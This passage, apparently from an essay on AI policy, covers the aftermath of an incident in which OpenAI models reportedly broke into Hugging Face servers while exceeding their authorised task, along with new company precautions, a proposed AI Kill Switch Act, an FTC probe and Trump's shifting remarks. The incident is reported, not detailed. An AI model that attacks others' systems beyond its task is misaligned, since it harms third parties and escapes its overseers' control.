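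The incident explains the new precautions much better. They came straight after it and address what went wrong by adding monitoring where there had been none, clarifying who must respond to an alert, and training models to stop when a task is impossible by rewarding them for it. OpenAI attributes the precautions both to the incident and to the abilities of its upcoming Astra models. The incident may also have made it easier to shelve GPT-6.1, because trouble staying within authorised tasks was no longer theoretical.

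Regulators probably added some pressure, but no new American law forced OpenAI to act. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that their draft is dated 13 July, before either company had announced anything. The incident helped them make a case they already had, much as *WarGames* helped the NSA. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But its duty to report incidents applies only outside "structured testing", so it might not have covered the break-in its sponsors cited.

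The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, may have been a more immediate concern. It began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic that summer and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. An actual agreement on limits, of the kind Altman and Brockman want, could lead to more lawsuits, so companies also had a legal reason to hesitate.

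Commercial interest can explain some of the caution. Businesses will not want an agent that ignores the limits of its task, and a company whose model attacks a stranger's servers may have to pay for the damage. OpenAI would also benefit if a shared limit held back its rivals. But commercial interest is a weaker explanation for pausing the largest training run, because the pause delayed the company's future products. It better explains why the delays were so short and why nobody offered to stop building more capable models without waiting for the others.

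### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Donald Trump, who could have imposed a limit on all of them, first dismissed the danger. On 14 September, eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Calling a warning a hoax goes further than saying it sounds like a film, because it implies that somebody made it up. Some of the most prominent people giving the warning worked for companies that his administration was counting on to stay ahead of China.

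His tone changed quickly. On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. According to Reuters, he told reporters in early November "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China. That month he discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details.

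No film seems to have influenced Trump here, and it is hard to tell what did. The July incident cannot be the whole reason, since he knew or could have known about it when he used the word "hoax". The resignations, the polls, the approaching midterm elections and his talks with Xi all gave him reasons to sound more concerned, whatever he privately believed. He had a task force within three weeks of denying there was a problem, while Reagan's directive came fifteen months after *WarGames*. But Reagan's directive gave agencies instructions about their computers, and Trump had not yet asked the AI companies to give anything up. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".
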